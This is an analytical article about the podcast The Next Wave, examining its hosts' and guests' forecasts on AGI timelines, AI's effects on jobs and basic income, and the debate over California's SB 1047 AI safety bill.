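# Matt Wolfe and Nathan Lands on The Next Wave podcast: AGI, risk and the future of work

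## What is The Next Wave, and who has spoken on it?

The Next Wave is a weekly podcast and YouTube show about artificial intelligence for people who run businesses. HubSpot, an American company that sells marketing and sales software, launched it in spring 2024 with Matt Wolfe and Nathan Lands as hosts. Most episodes are about products, such as which chatbot to pay for, how to build an app without knowing how to code, and how to make a video with an AI model. The hosts and their guests have also discussed how soon AI will match humans, what will happen to jobs, and whether governments should regulate the technology.

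Two terms recur in those conversations. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI that far exceeds people at virtually all of them. Speakers on the show set different thresholds for AGI, and the notes to a January 2025 episode use the phrase "basic AGI" without defining it.

### The show and its sponsor

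HubSpot's launch announcement, *Meet Your New Chief AI Officer*, offered business leaders "the Chief AI Officer they need", presenting the podcast as a substitute for an in-house executive in charge of AI. It promised the week's news in 40 minutes or less every Tuesday, along with advice on using AI to grow a company. In the announcement, Lands called AI a technology with "the potential to revolutionize every aspect of your business". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, unemployment or safety, but these subjects soon came up in conversation on the show. In the sixth episode, on 14 May 2024, the hosts answered listeners' questions about how AI would affect the economy.

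HubSpot Media's *The Next Wave* (2024) opened with a short trailer on 29 March 2024. The first full episode, on 9 April, was an interview with Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity. Later episodes were a mix of interviews and discussions of news and tools between Wolfe and Lands alone. Of the 61 numbered episodes up to 3 June 2025, 26 had no guest. The hosts' own opinions are most likely to appear in these episodes, since guests do most of the talking in interviews.

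By spring 2026, the podcast directory PlayPodcasts listed 105 recordings of HubSpot Media's *The Next Wave* (2024), about 70 hours in all: 102 numbered episodes, the trailer and two bonuses. The median length was 41 minutes, so HubSpot roughly kept its promise to keep episodes short, though some news discussions in early 2026 ran well past an hour. The size of the audience is harder to judge. Apple's page showed 57 ratings averaging 4.8 out of 5, and the Castbox app showed 254 subscribers, but neither figure covers YouTube.

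HubSpot is both the podcast's publisher and its advertiser. In the first months, the episode notes linked to its AI-powered sales and customer software. Later the company mostly offered free downloads: a "ChatGPT Bundle", a guide to building a custom chatbot, a playbook for AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out tasks with several steps), and several collections of Wolfe's favourite tools. It makes these offers whatever the mood of the episode. HubSpot Media put Wolfe's tools playbook at the top of the notes to episode 67, on AI replacing entire departments, and a sheet of prompts at the top of those to episode 96, on a social network for AI agents described in the title as "terrifying".

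HubSpot's involvement gives the programme a standing reason to end with practical advice on using AI at work, which may partly explain why some conversations about upheaval turn into advice to learn the tools. It doesn't show that HubSpot told the hosts what to think about AGI or risk.

### The two hosts

Wolfe is an entrepreneur who, according to HubSpot, began by building WordPress websites and blogging in the San Diego area. He is best known for Future Tools, a website that catalogues AI products, and he has a YouTube channel and a newsletter. Before The Next Wave he co-hosted a business podcast called Hustle & Flowchart. On the show in March 2025, he described how he was rebuilding the Future Tools site from scratch by "vibe coding", telling an AI in ordinary language what the software should do and letting it write the code.

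Lands has a background in games and cryptocurrency. HubSpot says he started working in virtual goods in 1999 and in crypto in 2011, and that he co-founded GameStreamer, which raised $10 million. He founded Lore, which the announcement describes as an AI holding company, and publishes a newsletter under the same name. On the show he has talked about making a game with one of OpenAI's models, learning Japanese with AI translation, and growing his Twitter following from 5,000 to 50,000 in a few months.

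Both men earn at least part of their living from other people's interest in AI. They also use the products constantly, so they know from experience what the tools could do in a given month. Neither man's biography includes research in machine learning, economics or public policy, so their forecasts are best read as those of well-informed enthusiasts.

### How the partnership thinned out

For a year the show matched its launch announcement. HubSpot Media named both hosts in the notes to each of the first 52 numbered episodes, from April 2024 to 1 April 2025. The first exception was episode 53, a week later, which Wolfe recorded without Lands at a conference held by the chipmaker Nvidia. Lands was back for the next two episodes. Episode 55, on 22 April 2025, is the last in which the two hosts talked without a guest.

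From then on they mostly worked apart. They jointly interviewed the head of the business-data company Crunchbase on 20 May 2025 (episode 59) and one more guest, the entrepreneur and podcaster Tom Bilyeu (episode 67). The Bilyeu interview is the last joint episode in the notes. HubSpot Media released episode 61 on 3 June 2025 and episode 83 on 4 November, an average of one a week. At that rate, episode 67 came out on 15 July.

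The separation changed whom each host interviewed. Wolfe spoke mainly to executives of large companies, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. Lands spoke almost entirely to start-up founders, such as Flo Crivello of Lindy, which makes AI agents for office work, and John Rush, who wanted to run a company with no employees. Any difference in tone between the hosts after the summer of 2025 may therefore be partly due to their guests. By then they had also largely stopped responding to each other on air, so most of their direct disagreements date from the first year.

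Maria Gharib was the first of Wolfe's new partners. She is head writer of Mindstream, a daily AI newsletter owned by HubSpot, and studied international affairs and politics before taking up AI journalism. She was a guest on episode 81, in October 2025. By November she was conducting interviews alone, and she then joined Wolfe for most of his episodes until 10 February 2026. Joe Fier also began as a guest. He hosts Hustle and Flowchart, the podcast Wolfe used to co-host, and co-founded a business that makes AI "clones" of people. Wolfe and Gharib interviewed him on 3 February 2026. Two weeks later he was presenting the show with Wolfe, and he continued through episode 102.

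Lands's last known appearance is episode 90, on 30 December 2025. He recorded it alone and demonstrated how he used ChatGPT to build Lore. HubSpot Media did not explain his absence from the twelve episodes that followed. The show's record of Wolfe's opinions therefore extends about three months beyond its record of Lands's.

*The Next Wave* stopped appearing weekly after episode 102, which was released on 25 March 2026. On 11 June, Apple's page for the podcast still listed that episode as the newest. The description on the page did not mention an ending and still invited listeners to join Matt Wolfe and Nathan Lands.

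### The guests

The notes list 58 different guests, counting every numbered episode except episode 82. This excludes the regular hosts, a guest host from HubSpot, and a bonus episode taken from another podcast.

| Occupation | Guests | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Founders and heads of start-ups and similar firms | 22 | Aravind Srinivas (Perplexity), Anton Osika (Lovable), Victor Riparbelli (Synthesia) |
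| Executives and other employees of technology companies | 22 | Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), Kevin Scott (Microsoft), Deepak Singh (Amazon Web Services) |
| Online creators and newsletter publishers | 10 | Matthew Berman (Forward Future), Mariya Sha (Python Simplified), Riley Brown |
| Investors | 3 | Anjney Midha (Andreessen Horowitz), Yohei Nakajima, Moritz Baier-Lentz (Lightspeed) |
| Others | 1 | Ariel Gonzalez, a marketing specialist |

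Some guests fit more than one category. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind but now runs it inside Google, Nakajima writes AI software as well as investing, and Bilyeu could as easily count as a creator. Reclassifying them would not change the overall pattern. About three quarters of the guests ran or worked for a company with something to sell, and most of the rest made their living explaining or financing AI products.

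Five of the guests were from Google and four from Microsoft. Two were HubSpot executives, and another, Adam Biddlecombe, had founded the newsletter that HubSpot bought. Nobody on the list was working at OpenAI or Anthropic at the time, although news about those two companies fills many of the episodes. The closest was Logan Kilpatrick, who had just left OpenAI for Google when he first appeared in May 2024. Six guests returned, Berman twice, so a few people's views appear more often than the guest count suggests.

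The notes introduce no guest as an alignment researcher (someone who studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), a labour economist or a campaigner for AI regulation. Safety came up in the conversations with Hassabis and Scott, but both were responsible for building the systems under discussion. Midha was the only guest whom HubSpot Media presented as an advocate on a particular law. He came on to oppose SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest AI models.

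The show's choice of guests limits how much weight agreement on it deserves, though a business podcast has no obligation to book economists. When host and guest share a view about jobs or regulation, the guest usually comes from the same side of the market, and listeners have seldom heard the opposing case from someone who holds it.

### What the episode notes can show

The fullest written record of the show is its episode notes, which contain a short description by the publisher and a list of topics with time stamps. The notes are reliable enough on who took part and roughly what came up, but poor on who believed what. For example, HubSpot Media's notes for Episode 34 summarize a 39-minute conversation about AI after the 2024 American election in eleven topic lines. One of them reads "Predicts accurately, but often wrong on timing." The line has no subject, so it might describe Wolfe, Lands,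 or a public figure they were discussing.

The descriptions are better because they often attach a topic to a name, but they contain errors throughout. Adobe's Generative Fill appears as "Gen Phil", and the Chinese model DeepSeek appears once as "DeepSteak". Automatic transcription produces errors like these, so the topic lines probably came at least partly from software. In the notes to episode 10, each host's name links to the other host's Twitter account.

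Titles need even more caution, because they are meant to attract clicks. The title of episode 53 attributes a claim about AI agents to "Nvidia's AI Chief", but the guests were a director of product marketing and a vice president for enterprise platforms. The title of episode 96 calls a website "terrifying", though HubSpot Media explains in the description that humans were mostly behind it.

A recording or transcript can show who said something and how firmly they said it. Without one, a topic listed in the notes shows little more than that the subject came up. A topic's absence from the notes is even weaker evidence, since a dozen short lines can easily miss a remark made during an hour of conversation.

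## When do Wolfe and Lands expect AGI?

HubSpot Media's notes to the main episodes on AGI give a range of 2025 to 2027, from a conversation between Wolfe and Lands in November 2024, and a prediction of "basic AGI" for 2025, from another six weeks later. The notes do not attribute either date to a particular host, but it is fair to infer that both took seriously the prospect of AGI within about three years. The next dated target on the show came from OpenAI. When Wolfe returned to the subject with other partners in early 2026, the topic lines on AGI gave no year.

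### November 2024: AGI "around 2025-2027"

Episode 34, on 26 November 2024, was mainly about what the coming Trump term would mean for technology. The hosts turned to AGI fifteen minutes in. The Next Wave's list of topics for the episode includes Sam Altman's expectation of AGI by 2025, "despite skepticism". Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is the only person named with a forecast. The wider range, which follows three minutes later, could be a host's own estimate or a summary of what AI executives were predicting. The notes also link to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who two months later said "powerful capabilities" were two to three years away.

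Neither date comes with a definition of AGI. A model that answers exam questions as well as a graduate may arrive years before one that can do a graduate's job for a month, and people have used the term for both.

The hosts also discussed slowing gains from training as a reason to expect AGI later. Until 2024, companies had improved their models largely through pretraining, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of writing to predict missing text. The computing power used to train leading models was growing more than fourfold a year. By late 2024, many observers thought the returns were shrinking, which would delay AGI if pretraining was the main way to reach it.

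OpenAI's o1 model, which the hosts discussed in the same episode, was already a partial answer. Progress had moved to a later stage of training, in which OpenAI taught o1 to reason by giving it problems with checkable answers, letting it write out its working, and reinforcing the working that led to correct results. On a test of PhD-level science questions, o1 scored about 70%, roughly the level of people with doctorates in the relevant fields. A year earlier, GPT-4 had done little better than guessing.

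Another topic line, "AI models don't learn in real-time conversations", is a different kind of objection. A model's internal settings are normally fixed once training ends. It can use what a person tells it during a conversation, because that text is part of its input, but the conversation doesn't change those settings. A human employee, by contrast, gets better at a job by doing it. Developers can save notes from past conversations and feed them back in, but this works better for facts than for skills learned through practice. How much this limitation delays AGI depends on how well such substitutes work and on whether the definition of AGI includes learning an unfamiliar job from experience.

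### From AGI to ASI

Late in the same episode comes the line "AGI leads to ASI due to intelligence." The notes give no reasoning, but the usual argument for that conclusion has four steps:

1. An AGI can do most intellectual work. AI research is intellectual work, so an AGI can probably do it.
2. Its owner can run many copies day and night, adding far more researchers than any company could hire.
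3. The copies find better ways to build AI, and the system they build is better at research than they were.
4. The cycle repeats until it produces ASI.

The word "most" weakens the first step, because a system could match people at most intellectual work and still fall short of the best AI researchers. An AI might also become an excellent AI researcher while remaining poor at much else, because training works especially well in programming and mathematics. The cycle would then begin before AGI arrived.

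Computing power limits the middle step of the argument, because copies need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas. In early 2025 training compute was growing about fourfold a year, and better algorithms were making each unit of it about three times as effective each year, so effective computing power was growing about twelvefold a year. If automated researchers fitted two years of algorithmic progress into one, the threefold gain would become ninefold and the total would rise to thirty-sixfold. That is a large acceleration, but better algorithms don't directly speed up the growth in training compute, which depends on chip factories, power stations and money.

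The last step depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If each advance makes the AI researchers 10% more productive but the next advance takes 20% more work, the process slows down. If the two figures are reversed, it speeds up. The definition of AGI doesn't determine which is right. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, forecast a fast version, with superhuman programmers, automated AI researchers and ASI arriving within months of one another in 2027.

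There is now evidence for the early part of the argument. In September 2026, OpenAI explained how it was using AI to speed up its own research, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also warned that faster progress was creating new dangers. This human-directed acceleration makes the later steps more plausible, but it does not show whether the process could sustain itself all the way to ASI.

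"Due to intelligence" could also mean something simpler. A machine that matched an expert in every field would have broader expertise than any one person. But it would not necessarily exceed the best specialist in each field, and ASI would have to do so by a wide margin.

### January 2025: o3 and "basic AGI"

By episode 40, on 7 January 2025, there was stronger evidence against the worry that progress was slowing. In December OpenAI had announced results for o3, the successor to o1. The model outperformed human experts on the PhD-level science test. It also solved about a quarter of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. Earlier models could solve hardly any of them. One topic in The Next Wave's *AI Predictions That Will Completely Change Life In 2025* is that a "new paradigm might solve frontier math problems".

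Part of that paradigm was to use more computing power when answering. A model can write out a longer chain of reasoning, find mistakes and try another approach. It can also attempt the same problem hundreds of times and give its most frequent answer, which is probably one of the ways OpenAI improved o3. OpenAI had already shown that o1's accuracy on programming problems kept rising as it worked on them for up to 100 times longer.

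The drawback was that a company pays for extra thinking on every question, whereas it pays for a training run once and can spread that cost over all its users. A thousand attempts at a problem cost roughly a thousand times as much as one. The notes list "significant cost challenges" alongside the gains from more computing. A later line, that o3 agents "may eventually benefit regular users", suggests that at least one host saw the cost as temporary.

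o3 mattered to forecasts of AGI because it gave developers a second way to improve a model when larger training runs disappointed. Altman said that month that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI". But o3's results were strongest in mathematics, science and programming, where a computer can check the answer and use it for further training. Success is harder to judge in business strategy or writing, so o3 was better evidence for a coming AI scientist than for AGI.

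The forecast in episode 40 is "Basic AGI emerging by 2025", and the notes again do not name the speaker. The episode came out a week into 2025, so "by" presumably meant during that year. The best clue to what "basic" meant is the description, in which AI tools take over routine tasks and leave people free for more complex work. If that was the standard, it was far lower than the usual one for AGI, and much of the disagreement about whether AGI was close would be about what the term means.

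Doubts about whether training would keep improving models persisted after o3. In the late summer of 2025, they were still common enough that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI responded on the show to the idea of a training "wall" (episode 73). The term can mean either that pretraining stops producing much improvement or that every method does. Only the second would rule out AGI for long, and the reasoning models were already strong evidence against it.

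### November 2025: OpenAI's automated researcher

Wolfe spoke to Matthew Berman, who makes videos about AI, in episode 83 on 4 November 2025. They had a more precise target to discuss, because OpenAI had announced a week earlier that it aimed to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reports that Pachocki said the company planned to have a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026, followed by one that could run independent research projects.

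An automated researcher has to do one kind of work well, whereas AGI has to match people at most kinds, from legal argument to planning a school timetable. The narrower target is easier to check because other researchers can examine what the system produces. Altman chose it partly for that reason, and TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes him as saying he would rather define such a researcher than "satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI".

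An AI that conducts research to improve itself is a narrower target than AGI, but it could have larger consequences. The Information described such a system as a long-standing "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI. It would be the first step in the argument from AGI to ASI, even if no one called it AGI.

Wolfe and Berman also discussed the panel that was to verify AGI. Under a new agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest backer, a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft would keep certain exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI. OpenAI added in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* that the two companies would go on sharing revenue until the panel verified AGI. OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to resist, which explains why they wanted an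 outside judge.

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison describes an earlier test that defined AGI as systems capable of earning about $100 billion in profit, the total early investors were entitled to. A company could reach that figure with a popular product that fell well short of human abilities, or miss it with a brilliant one that was expensive to run. The panel was a more sensible test, but it didn't last. Willison calls the AGI clause "now deceased" in the URL of his 27 April 2026 post, so a panel's verdict is unlikely to settle the show's forecasts.

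### Early 2026: paths without dates

Wolfe's last recorded discussions of AGI on the show took place without Lands. Episode 96, on 10 February 2026, was mostly about a social network for AI agents, but near the end Wolfe and Maria Gharib discussed a "Pathway to AGI Through Modalities". Modalities are the forms of information a model can handle, such as text, images, sound and video. The idea is that a system limited to text misses much of what people know about the world. This is somewhat persuasive for work that involves seeing and listening. It is less convincing as a complete route to AGI, because a model that loses track of long projects would still do so if it could handle video.

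The following week Wolfe and Joe Fier discussed a widely shared essay by the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer. HubSpot Media summarizes the essay's subject in the notes to episode 97 as "why AI is moving even faster than most people realize". The hosts discussed the essay for about six minutes and then moved on to "tools that build tools", which the notes describe as the path to AGI. This resembles the argument from episode 34, except that the tools need not be AGI when the process starts. Software that writes software can speed up AI development well before it can do most other jobs.

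Wolfe and Fier then talked about real-world skills and taste, where humanity "still wins (for now)". "For now" implies that at least one of them expected the advantage to shrink, but the notes don't include a timeline. They closed with advice to wake up and pay attention. That advice would apply whether AGI was one year away or ten, so it reveals little about either man's forecast.

### How the forecasts have fared

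| Forecast | Who made it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2025 | Altman, as reported in episode 34 | Missed |
| AGI around 2025–2027 | Not named | Open until the end of 2027 |
| "Basic AGI" by 2025 | Not named | Too vague to score |
| AGI leads to ASI | Not named | No date, and depends on AGI arriving first |
| Automated AI researcher by March 2028 | OpenAI | Open, with the interim goal met |

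Altman's date is the easiest to judge. METR, a group that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. A system that often failed at an afternoon's work did not match people across most intellectual tasks. In January 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, in *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026), looked back at Elon Musk's forecast that chatbots would become smarter than humans in 2025 and Altman's that fully autonomous AIs would enter the workforce that year, neither of which had come true.

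Concern about slowing training has become a weak reason to expect a long delay, even if pretraining alone was yielding less in 2024. In November 2026 METR reported that its measure of the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours. Those tasks were mostly in software and had checkable answers, so the results are weaker evidence about other occupations.

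OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had met its interim goal of building a research intern, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. The company defined the intern as a system for "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including work that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is roughly consistent with METR's 27 hours, which is a little over three working days. Running independent projects is harder, because the system must also decide which questions are worth asking and recognize when an approach has failed.

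The range from episode 34 looks more plausible in late 2026 than it did at the start of the year. In its November update, the AI Futures Project forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Its forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would exceed the definition of AGI used here. If that happens, the unnamed speaker's range will have held, though only in its final year.

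## What do they expect AI to do to jobs?

Most of the talk about work on the show doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, because Wolfe, Lands and their guests were usually describing tools they already used. They drew three conclusions that are easy to confuse. The first is that AI will take over the dull parts of people's jobs and leave them the creative parts, and the second is that a few people with AI can do what used to take a large team. The third and most far-reaching is that paid work could become scarce enough for the economy to need new rules. The first two often describe the same software. When it takes over half of an employee's tasks, she may see free time while her employer sees a way to save half her salary.

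### Handing over the routine work

The hopeful view recurs throughout the January 2025 predictions episode. One example in The Next Wave's notes is a small desktop program, built quickly with AI, that converts files to JPEGs. Probably no programmer lost work to it, since few people would hire one for so small a job.

A host gave Tom Bilyeu a larger example in July 2025. EA Sports had used AI to put the faces of real college players into an American football game, 11,000 of them according to HubSpot Media's notes to an earlier episode. The host said the company's artists would have needed years to do this by hand. He also said nobody would want to spend years replacing faces, which is probably true, although the artists would have been paid for it.

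Lands described his hopes for AI and work most clearly in his conversation with John Rush, a founder trying to run a company without employees. According to HubSpot's transcript, Lands expects technology to do "a lot of the boring work" and people to spend more time outdoors and with their families.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also spoke of handing over "mundane admin work" when Wolfe asked him how soon an agent could take on a week's worth of tasks. He hoped an agent would be able to plan and book a holiday in about a year. The main obstacle was reliability, because small errors compound. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a hundred-step task without a mistake only about 37% of the time, unless it detects and corrects its errors. A person therefore has to check the work, which can be as dull as doing it.

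Who gains the saved time depends on who owns the business. In February 2026 Wolfe and Maria Gharib talked to Joe Fier about AI "clones" that answer an expert's repetitive questions. One topic in HubSpot Media's notes is "AI Transforming Jobs, Not Replacing". That description fits a consultant who gets her afternoons back better than it fits the assistant who used to answer the questions.

### A few people doing the work of a team

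HubSpot Media called the Bilyeu episode *How Tom Bilyeu Uses AI + Why He'll Never Hire Again* and promised a "five-member A.I. department". Bilyeu described something more modest, a set of customized versions of ChatGPT, each with its own instructions and examples for one job, such as researching a video or writing its opening. He didn't trust them to work unsupervised. He said AI did "maybe forty percent of the work" and he still had to supply the taste and correct the mistakes.

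Bilyeu said his company, Impact Theory, had not fired anyone to make way for AI. When somebody left or was fired for cause, the company tried to combine that person's work with a colleague's and gave the colleague AI tools. If AI takes 40% of the effort out of every job, three jobs shrink to 1.8 jobs' worth of work, which two people can cover. A firm willing to wait for people to leave could lose a third of its staff without laying anyone off for AI.

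The effect was much larger in his video-game studio. Creating a new character used to take about ten people, not all full-time, three months. Bilyeu said one person could now do it in an afternoon, provided the character walked on two legs, at about 80% of the quality a specialist would produce. He also wished he had started the game two years later, because he could have saved millions of dollars on artwork, much of which presumably went to artists.

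Rush went further and aimed to run his whole organization with AI. He told Lands he was about 80% of the way there and had done that year's accounting and taxes with AI. He made around twenty prototypes a week, and said a design change that took three days with a human designer now took three minutes. His software also wrote a hundred articles a month for one product, and he improved the best three himself.

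But Rush still used people for programming. For most of his roughly twenty projects, he had a partner who worked with AI coding tools and also did what he called "the real coding". So a business with no employees could still have many people working on it. He also explained why his method suited new ventures. Most of the ideas would fail anyway, so at that stage he cared more about cost than quality, which a hospital or a payroll department can't do.

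Some of the show's larger numbers are less impressive than they first appear. In August 2025, HubSpot Media released an episode hosted by Lands titled *The AI Tool That Works Like 40 Employees (Saved 2000 Hours)*. One full-time employee works about 2,000 hours in a year, and 40 employees would work that many in little more than a week.

In May 2025, Lands and Matan Grinberg, co-founder of the AI coding company Factory, tried to build a rival to the electronic-signature company DocuSign live on the show. Lands later recalled viewers asking whether they had really cloned all of DocuSign, and said they had cloned one part of it. Building a working copy of a product in under an hour is a real achievement for two people, but DocuSign's customers also pay for security, legal reliability and support when a contract goes missing.

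Even so, the direction of the claim seems right. In early 2025, Wolfe was rebuilding his own website without writing the code by hand, and the tools have improved a great deal since. It is less clear whether smaller teams will mean fewer jobs or more teams. Rush hoped for more teams. He complained that a hundred people were now building the same company and imagined them building a hundred different ones. He conceded that this might never happen, and it would also depend on those companies finding customers.

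### What is left for programmers

The hosts discussed programming jobs early on, in an interview with Mariya Sha on 25 June 2024. Sha teaches Python programming on her YouTube channel, Python Simplified. HubSpot's *Are Coding Jobs at Risk?* (2024) describes her as both sceptical and hopeful about AI's effect on coding work.

One topic of the argument listed in the notes was confusion over AI models and documentation, the manuals that explain how a piece of software works. This was a real weakness at the time, because a model trained on last year's manual could write code for functions that no longer existed. Another topic was the opposite claim, that AI is better at handling fast change. A third was the prospect of people who can't code making software, which was presented as a good thing. It isn't clear from the notes which points were Sha's and which were the hosts' replies.

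The most durable idea in the conversation was that engineering and coding are ways of solving problems, with AI helping. A year later, Wolfe's interview with Anton Osika, whose company Lovable sells software that writes code, included the topic "Engineers as Problem Translators". Besides writing code, a programmer has to find out what a client needs, choose a design and check that the code does the job. That is a good reason to expect programmers to still be needed when code is no longer written by hand, but only while AI is worse than they are at those other steps.

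Grinberg came back in September 2025 to discuss that change. In HubSpot Media's recording, he predicted that developers would write "zero percent of their code" and would delegate it to agents. Lands asked whether writing code line by line would become a niche taste, like vinyl records. Grinberg agreed to a certain extent, but he expected running twenty or even a hundred agents at once to become a new skill. His hiring plans also suggested that people would still be needed, as Factory had just raised $50 million and he intended to spend it on more engineering, product and sales staff.

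Grinberg also explained why AI can produce a lot of code and little else. He described software development as a pipeline that runs from planning to coding, then to testing, review and documentation. Widening one section of a pipe doesn't get more water through. If coding took 30% of the time on a project and AI made it instantaneous, the project would still take 70% as long as before.

Grinberg was responding to an MIT study that, as Lands described it, found that 95% of AI pilots were failing. He blamed how companies measured success. They counted the lines of code AI generated or asked developers how productive they felt, but he thought they should look at whether a feature reached customers before a competitor's did. This diagnosis suited his business, because Factory sold to whole engineering organizations while, by his account, most rivals targeted individual programmers. It is still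 a good reason to be wary of any statistic about how much code AI writes.

A company that sped up every stage of software development would still be limited by how much new software people want. Rush told Lands that the first version of a product often failed because nobody wanted it. This limit matters more for employment than slow testing and review do, because speeding those up would help companies release more programs without giving anyone a reason to use them.

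### Learning the tools early

Wolfe told Hassabis that people commenting on his videos were worried about privacy and about losing their jobs to AI. He asked how a company like DeepMind could earn the public's trust. Hassabis talked about curing diseases, protecting privacy and buying from companies that act responsibly. He did not mention jobs, and Wolfe moved on to smart glasses.

The show's usual advice is to learn AI tools. When Wolfe interviewed DJ Sampath, who runs AI products at the networking company Cisco, one of the topics was "Embrace AI for Job Security". Bilyeu said every employee at Impact Theory must find a way for AI to make some part of their job easier.

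This is sound advice for an individual. If Bilyeu merges two jobs, he will presumably keep the person who can do both with AI. The advice is much weaker for a whole occupation. Suppose a hundred people write product descriptions for a living and AI doubles what each can produce. If shops want no more descriptions than before, they will need only fifty writers, even if all hundred learn the tools. Training would help a writer keep one of those jobs, but the advantage would fade as the others caught up.

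Employment holds up only if demand grows as fast as productivity. Demand can grow that fast because lower costs usually mean lower prices, and people may then buy far more. Cheaper computing created many programming jobs this way. But shops need only so many product descriptions, and Rush's abandoned products show that cheap software doesn't automatically find users.

In some jobs, learning the tools doesn't even help the individual much. In October 2025, Wolfe and Gharib discussed Yelp's AI receptionist. Gharib pointed out that it cost a business $99 a month, less than a human receptionist, and needed no lunch breaks. A receptionist who learns everything about such a system may still offer nothing that justifies the higher cost.

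Losses of this kind can be hard to see because a job that disappears after someone resigns isn't counted as a layoff. People looking for work may be the first to notice. Bilyeu's company reduced its headcount without laying anyone off for AI, and the Amazon topic line is also about hiring, not firing.

### Basic income or payment for data

In the show's first few months, the possibility that the economy would have to change came up when Wolfe and Lands answered listeners' questions in episode 6 and when they spoke to Alvin Graylin, a virtual-reality executive, in episode 17. A year later, Lands's interview with Flo Crivello of Lindy ended with a choice between "Post-Work Utopia" and "Tech-Dystopia".

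The fullest discussion was with Bilyeu. One of the hosts, probably Wolfe, was uneasy about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. He thought it might lead to something like the film *WALL-E*, in which people with no work and no worries grow fat in front of screens. Bilyeu agreed, and said people would face a "meaning crisis" if energy became almost free and robots did the work.

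He supported this with an experiment from the late 1960s, in which John Calhoun gave a colony of mice all the food and shelter they could want. The colony grew, turned violent, stopped breeding and died out. Bilyeu blamed the lack of struggle, but Calhoun put more of the blame on crowding, so the experiment is poor evidence about idleness. A basic income also doesn't stop anyone from working. Bilyeu and the host feared a world without useful jobs, but people in that world would still need an income.

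Bilyeu also objected that governments have money to redistribute only because entrepreneurs create things worth more than they cost. This argument is stronger today than in the future he described, where robots make almost everything cheaply. A basic income should be easier to pay for in that future, and the difficult question is who owns the robots. Bilyeu expected AI to make inequality worse.

To find meaning, he suggested having children and, eventually, going on quests in virtual worlds. He was developing a video game at the time. Rush had expected the same a week earlier but found it bleak. He told Lands that by 2050 people might sit in windowless buildings with their brains connected to computers, playing games because nothing else needed doing. Lands didn't want to live like that. He thought some people would play all the time, but most for only a couple of hours in the evening.

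Wolfe returned to the subject with Fier in March 2026, after they had discussed DoorDash Tasks, which pays people to help train AI in the physical world. The notes list "Future Economy: UBI or Data Payment?" as a topic, followed 64 seconds later by data privacy. The two ideas solve different problems, because a basic income supports people who have nothing to sell, whereas payment for data is a wage. That wage will be low if thousands of others can supply the same recording of someone folding a shirt, and it will probably stop once the robot has learned to fold.

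## How do they see the risks of AI and its regulation?

The show's fullest argument about regulation came from a guest, Anjney Midha, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Wolfe and Lands interviewed him on 16 July 2024 about SB 1047, California's proposed AI safety law. The Next Wave's *SB 1047* lists three objections: the bill could force AI companies out of California, favour big technology firms over small developers, and weaken America's lead in AI. Midha also promoted StopSB1047.com, a site for organizing opposition. The notes don't include either host's response, though the episode's title, "The Bill That Could Hinder AI Progress", matches Midha's position.

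### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a state senator, aimed the bill at the most expensive models. By the summer of 2024 it covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than $100 million. The developer of such a model would have to protect it from theft, keep the ability to shut it down, and write a safety plan. Before release, the developer would have to assess whether the model could help cause a disaster, such as a biological attack or a cyberattack doing $500 million of damage. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

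A month before the episode, Midha (2024) argued in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* that legal liability would drive companies away, because no rational founder would risk jail or financial ruin to build a better model. The risk of jail came from a rule that developers certify their models to a new state agency under penalty of perjury. Wiener removed the agency and the perjury penalty in August.

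Wiener responded to concerns about relocation mainly by saying that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, wherever its offices were. A developer that moved to Texas would still have to comply unless it also gave up its Californian customers. Nathan Calvin, who helped shape the bill, questioned how much new liability it created. He told 80,000 Hours, which produces a podcast on global problems, that some companies seemed to think nobody could sue them for harm caused by software, although ordinary law contains no such exemption.

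Liability was still in dispute when Calvin debated the policy researcher Dean Ball in The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA’s AI Bill SB 1047*. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care", a standard that courts usually apply after something has gone wrong. A developer could therefore follow its safety plan without knowing whether a judge would find the plan adequate.

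### Would it have hurt small companies?

Midha began his argument about small firms with the law's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. He said that as algorithms improve, models trained with far fewer calculations will match those that once needed that many, so the law would soon cover much more than the largest models. But a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations falls below the threshold, however capable it is.

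Cheaper computing could bring more developers above 10²⁶, but the cost test would then exempt them. If a training run costs $120 million and the price of computing halves, the same run costs $60 million and the bill no longer covers it. Midha replied that nobody had defined the cost of training, which might include salaries, data or earlier failed runs, and that large companies could afford lawyers to argue about it. His complaint is fair for a company spending $90 million but has little bearing on one spending $5 million.

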